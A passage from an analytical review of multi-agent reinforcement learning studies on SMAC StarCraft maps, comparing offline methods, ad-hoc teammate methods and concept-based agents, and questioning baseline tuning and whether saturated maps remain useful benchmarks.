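| 10m_vs_11m | no | 80.6 | 87.5 | 33.8 | 66.9 |
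| 13 marines against 15 | no | 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

On the six original maps in the table, HiSSD and STAIRS-Former perform about equally with expert recordings, averaging 81% and 79%. With replay recordings, STAIRS-Former averages 45% and HiSSD 29%. Over all battles and recordings, STAIRS-Former averages 67.4%, compared with 57.2% for HiSSD. Its average falls to 57.3% without the dropped units, the two memories and the repeated processing of the list, so these additions account for nearly all of its lead.

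On the map 10m_vs_11m, the number of runs needed to confirm a gap between two algorithms depends on the task. In ordinary training, MAPPO and IPPO differed by four points, which would take about 40 runs per algorithm to confirm. With replay recordings, STAIRS-Former and HiSSD differ by 33 points, which would take about two runs by the same rough formula.

Offline methods could probably close much of their remaining gap to a perfect win rate. On 8m_vs_9m, tuned QMIX won every game after training on that map, while the best offline policy in the table won about half. It is less clear whether offline methods could improve on the battle of 13 marines against 15, because Jeon and colleagues do not report how often a team trained on that battle would win. If such a team would also lose nearly every game, the battle is useless for ranking offline methods.

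### Unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together can develop private conventions, such as who shoots at the nearest enemy. A newcomer that doesn't know the convention may waste shots even if it fights well. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on 3s_vs_5z, 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m. The learning algorithm controls a number of units drawn at random before each game, and the rest belong to a team already trained with IQL, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO or IPPO.

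The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a team's payoff according to what each member contributes. Shapley Machine applies it by subtracting from the team's reward the part that the other agents' value estimates account for. In theory it subtracts all of this part, but Wang and colleagues multiplied it by 0.01 or less in their experiments because early estimates are unreliable, so they tested only a mild version of the idea.

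The baseline was POAM, an algorithm for the same task that predicts what its teammates will observe and do. After 20 million steps, Shapley Machine outperformed POAM on 3s_vs_5z and 5m_vs_6m but only matched it on the two larger maps. One possible reason is that the two methods are more alike on the larger maps. There, Shapley Machine computes its training targets over the full length of a game, as POAM does, whereas it normally uses fewer future steps. Wang and colleagues plot the average return, again with a maximum of 20, but do not list final scores, so the exact gap to the maximum is unknown.

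In this first study, the pretrained teams were the same in training and testing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, added teammates that were new at test time:

- When the new teammates came from familiar algorithms but different training runs, Shapley Machine did better than POAM on every map except 10m_vs_11m.
- When they came from unfamiliar algorithms, a simpler version that gives each agent the full team reward was as good or better in most cases. The agents had trained with teammates from MAPPO, QMIX and IQL and met teammates from IPPO and VDN.

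This is a good use of the original maps because the battles vary as teammates change, even though the armies and starting positions stay the same. A fixed sequence of actions is therefore less likely to work, though neither study tested agents that observe only the timestep.

The average return is hard to interpret, however. If four of the five marines on 5m_vs_6m belong to a strong QMIX team, the return may be high whatever the fifth does. The 2026 study averages over different numbers of newcomers, which makes its confidence intervals wide, so Wang and colleagues also report results separately for each number.

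Researchers can also study unfamiliar teammates without SMAC. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) uses HeMAC, an environment in which observers help drones find moving targets.

### Switching off parts of a winning team

A perfect score helps in some experiments, because anything that harms the team's play then shows up as lost games. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 3s_vs_5z in this way to explain agents' decisions. In its method, ELV, each agent condenses what it has observed into 16 "concepts" and computes its action values from them. Each concept is scored from 0 to 1 by how strongly it is present.

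The network learns its concepts without being given their meanings. The researchers labelled 11 of them afterwards by checking which part of the observation each one helped most to reconstruct. They then fixed one concept at a time at 0 or 1 and let the team play ten games. With no concept fixed, the team won all ten.

| Label of the concept | Wins in 10 games, fixed at 0 | Wins in 10 games, fixed at 1 |
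|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Own state | 0 | 6 |
| Movement direction | 1 | 7 |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Last action | 6 | 9 |
| Enemy 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Unit type | 8 | 7 |
| Teammate 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Teammate 2 | 9 | 9 |

With ten games per setting, only the largest effects are certain. If two equally good teams lose four of their 20 games between them, all four losses fall on the same team about 9% of the time, so a drop from ten wins to six could be luck. A drop from ten wins to one or none is too large to be luck.

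The experiment shows that the agents rely on four of the concepts, but it doesn't confirm that the labels are right. The five zealots are identical, so it is odd that the team loses every game when "enemy 3" is fixed and only three when "enemy 5" is. The concept may include information that its label doesn't describe, or fixing it may produce combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the label is right, hiding the third zealot from the agents' observations should make the team lose about as often as fixing the concept does.

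Sun and colleagues also tracked the "enemy 1" concept through one game. It was strong when that zealot was near, weakened as the distance grew, and dropped sharply when the zealot died. This supports the label better than the lost games do, but it covers only one concept in one game.

### Ordinary training in 2026

*Escaping Local Views* also compares ELV with other methods in ordinary training on 12 original maps. On the easy maps, QMIX, QPLEX and ELV all win nearly every game. On the hardest maps, ELV ends training well ahead of QMIX and VDN. Sun and colleagues attribute this lead to the concepts, which they think help agents cope with partial observations.

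The comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts, because ELV trains with the Adam optimizer and the baselines with RMSProp. In the 2021 experiments of Hu and colleagues, switching from RMSProp to Adam was enough to raise QMIX's win rate on corridor from 0% to 100%. VDN also reached 98% on corridor and 87% on 6h_vs_8z in 2021, with better settings and longer training. In the new study, plain VDN stays near 0% on both maps, which the study attributes to VDN's "limited representational capacity".

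ELV agents may also have more information during test games than QMIX and VDN agents, which do not communicate. According to the paper's equations, each ELV agent's action values depend on a summary of all the agents' concepts, even at test time. This amounts to communication, which SMAC's rule of decentralised execution excludes.

Comparing versions of ELV is more informative, because they use the same optimizer. ELV receives an extra exploration reward when its concepts change in ways it did not predict. With this reward it won over 90% of its games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and without it the agents got stuck with a poor strategy. This is good evidence that the reward helps under these settings, although tuned QMIX had already reached 93% on the same map without an exploration reward.

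*MAGIC*, the 2026 study of causal influence between agents, lists its scores, so the same check can be done numerically. The last column of the table below gives the results Hu and colleagues got in 2021 by tuning QMIX for each map.

| Map | QMIX in *MAGIC* | New method in *MAGIC* | QMIX tuned in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 92.4 | 97.8 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 78.5 | 95.6 | 90 |
| corridor | 48.2 | 83.4 | 100 |
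| 6h_vs_8z | 58.6 | 85.2 | 93 |
| MMM2 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 100 |
| **Average** | **70** | **90** | **97** |

The new method leads QMIX by 20 points within its own study but is seven points behind the tuned QMIX of 2021, which it beats only on 5m_vs_6m. Map-by-map tuning somewhat inflated the 2021 scores, so this doesn't prove that QMIX is better. But settings and training can change QMIX's own score by more than the new method's 20-point lead.

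### Whether to keep using the maps

Ott and colleagues suggest that abandoning a saturated benchmark may be better than continuing to use it. This fits ordinary training on SMAC well, because equally well-tuned algorithms tie on most maps. It is much less convincing for offline learning, where scores on 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m still differ widely. Even then, researchers have to choose the recordings carefully, since good recordings of 3m leave no room for improvement.

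Rashid and colleagues recommended keeping the Easy maps as sanity checks for new code, and Sun and colleagues use them in much this way, to check that their additions do not hurt performance on simple tasks. An easy map will reveal that an algorithm fails to learn at all. It may not reveal a fault in the observations, because agents that observed only the timestep did as well as normal ones on 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z. Agents given meaningless observations by mistake could still reach win rates near 100%. The map 5m_vs_6m is a better check, since agents that observed only the timestep did not learn a good policy there.

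Researchers can also use the maps to measure how fast an algorithm learns. The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues limits methods that learn from stored games to 2 million steps, and Sun and colleagues use the same limit on nine of their 12 maps. Many algorithms are still far from their final scores at that point, so their learning curves differ. But the optimizer and the number of parallel games also affect the speed, so the comparison is only fair if every method gets the same tuning. Step counts also don't reflect differences in computing time. ELV needs more of it than QMIX for the same number of steps because it trains several extra networks.

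Gorsane and colleagues also advise researchers to use more than one benchmark, and all the SMAC studies in this section do. Lee and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues add SMACv2, simulated robots and the multi-agent particle environment. Wang and colleagues add a chase task from the particle environment, and Sun and colleagues add SMACv2 and a game in which agents collect food.

A second benchmark is most useful when its results differ from the first's. For example, MAC-Flow and DoF perform equally well on the original maps, but DoF does slightly better on SMACv2. A second benchmark can't correct an unfair comparison, though. ELV's baselines also keep their default settings on SMACv2, so ELV's lead there has the same weakness as its lead on corridor.
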